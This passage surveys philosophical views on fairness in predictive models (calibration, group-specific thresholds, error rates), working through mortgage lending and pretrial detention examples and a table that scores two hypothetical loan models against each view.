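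Hedden compares this with charging people to drive in a city during rush hour. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor people's incomes. A government could cut taxes for people on low incomes instead of abandoning the charge or adding exemptions. Likewise, a lender could keep an accurate model while someone else addresses the inequality. Hedden accepts that this may be politically impossible, and that developers usually can't change taxes or housing policy. In some such cases, there is good reason to change or abandon even a fair predictor.

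Other philosophers don't separate prediction from decision so sharply, because most predictors exist to support particular decisions. Someone has to choose a yes/no model's threshold, for example, and that choice involves a judgement about which mistakes are worse. This explains part of the disagreement, because calibration mainly tests whether scores are good evidence, while selection rates and error rates also depend on what the organisation does with that evidence.

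### Whether separate thresholds are unequal treatment

Suppose a bank approves young applicants with a 40 per cent chance of repaying but rejects experienced applicants with the same chance. The experienced applicants can object that the bank holds them to a higher standard. Long thinks this can be justified, but only if mistakes do different amounts of harm in the two groups. The best threshold is still k / (k + 1), where a bad loan does k times as much harm as rejecting someone who would repay. If the two harms are equal for experienced applicants, their threshold is 50 per cent. If rejecting a good borrower does twice as much harm as a bad loan among young applicants, perhaps because they have nowhere else to borrow, their threshold is 33 per cent. Long makes a similar point about detention before trial, which may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities. That could justify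 requiring a higher risk before detaining them. Base rates don't appear in the formula, so a lower base rate is not in itself a reason for a different threshold.

A single threshold can also hide unequal treatment, because applying it to everyone is fair only if a given score is equally good evidence for each group. Suppose 80 per cent of white defendants with a score of 8 would be arrested again, but only 60 per cent of Black defendants with that score. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 is in effect accepting weaker evidence against Black defendants.

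The reason for using separate thresholds therefore matters. Affirmative action in college admissions may admit a Black applicant with a lower predicted chance of graduating. Fleisher defends this as a way to redress past injustice and promote diversity. But he also cites philosopher Clinton Castro's example of a system that flags women as likely to be violent on weaker evidence than men, only so that the false positive rates match. The women it wrongly flags bear a burden because men commit more violence, and the lower threshold does not redress any injustice.

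Separate thresholds sometimes achieve very little. The calibrated model gives young workers without a steady income a 5 per cent chance of repaying, so the bank would approve them only if it considered rejecting a good borrower at least 19 times as harmful as making a bad loan.

An organisation can also use group membership without applying different thresholds. Hellman suggests that housing instability might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people. A model given each person's race could use housing instability only where it is informative, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Hellman argues that American law permits more uses of this kind than many developers assume.

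### How the views judge the two mortgage models

The table shows what each view implies if the bank turns the models' answers into scores. The calibrated model's scores are 55 per cent for a yes and 5 per cent for a no. For the equal-error model, a bank that ignores age would use the overall repayment rates, 47 per cent for a yes and 14 per cent for a no.

| View | Equal-error model | Calibrated model |
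|---|---|---|
| Hedden: scores should be calibrated within groups | Fails, because a yes is much less reliable for young workers | Passes |
| Long: thresholds should reflect the costs of mistakes | Acceptable if those costs justify a threshold of about 20% | Acceptable for any threshold between 5% and 55% |
| Grant: equally qualified people should have equal chances | Passes if the people who repaid were the qualified ones | Fails if the young repayers it rejected were good risks all along |
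| Eva: average scores should differ as much as base rates | Fails, because the averages differ by 3 points and the base rates by 23 | Passes |
| Hellman: unequal error ratios are a warning sign | No warning | Strong warning |
| Past injustice: an unjust base rate doesn't excuse a gap | A gap of 9 points needs justifying | A gap of 47 points needs justifying |

Hu and Fleisher would need more than these figures to judge either model. Hu would ask whether grouping applicants by age is the right way to interpret any particular applicant's score, and Fleisher would ask why young workers repay less often.

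The sharpest disagreement is about the 90 young workers the calibrated model rejects even though they would repay. Hedden and Long can say that the bank did its best with the evidence it had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve its accuracy for that group without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. On that view, the bank must also ask whether it could have obtained better evidence.

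Suppose records of rent payments would let the bank approve 80 more young workers, 60 of whom would repay. The TPR for young workers would rise from 55 to 85 per cent, while their FPR would rise only from 5 to about 6 per cent. The share of approved young workers who repay would rise from 55 to 61 per cent. No experienced worker would lose a loan, and the bank would not need a separate threshold for young workers.
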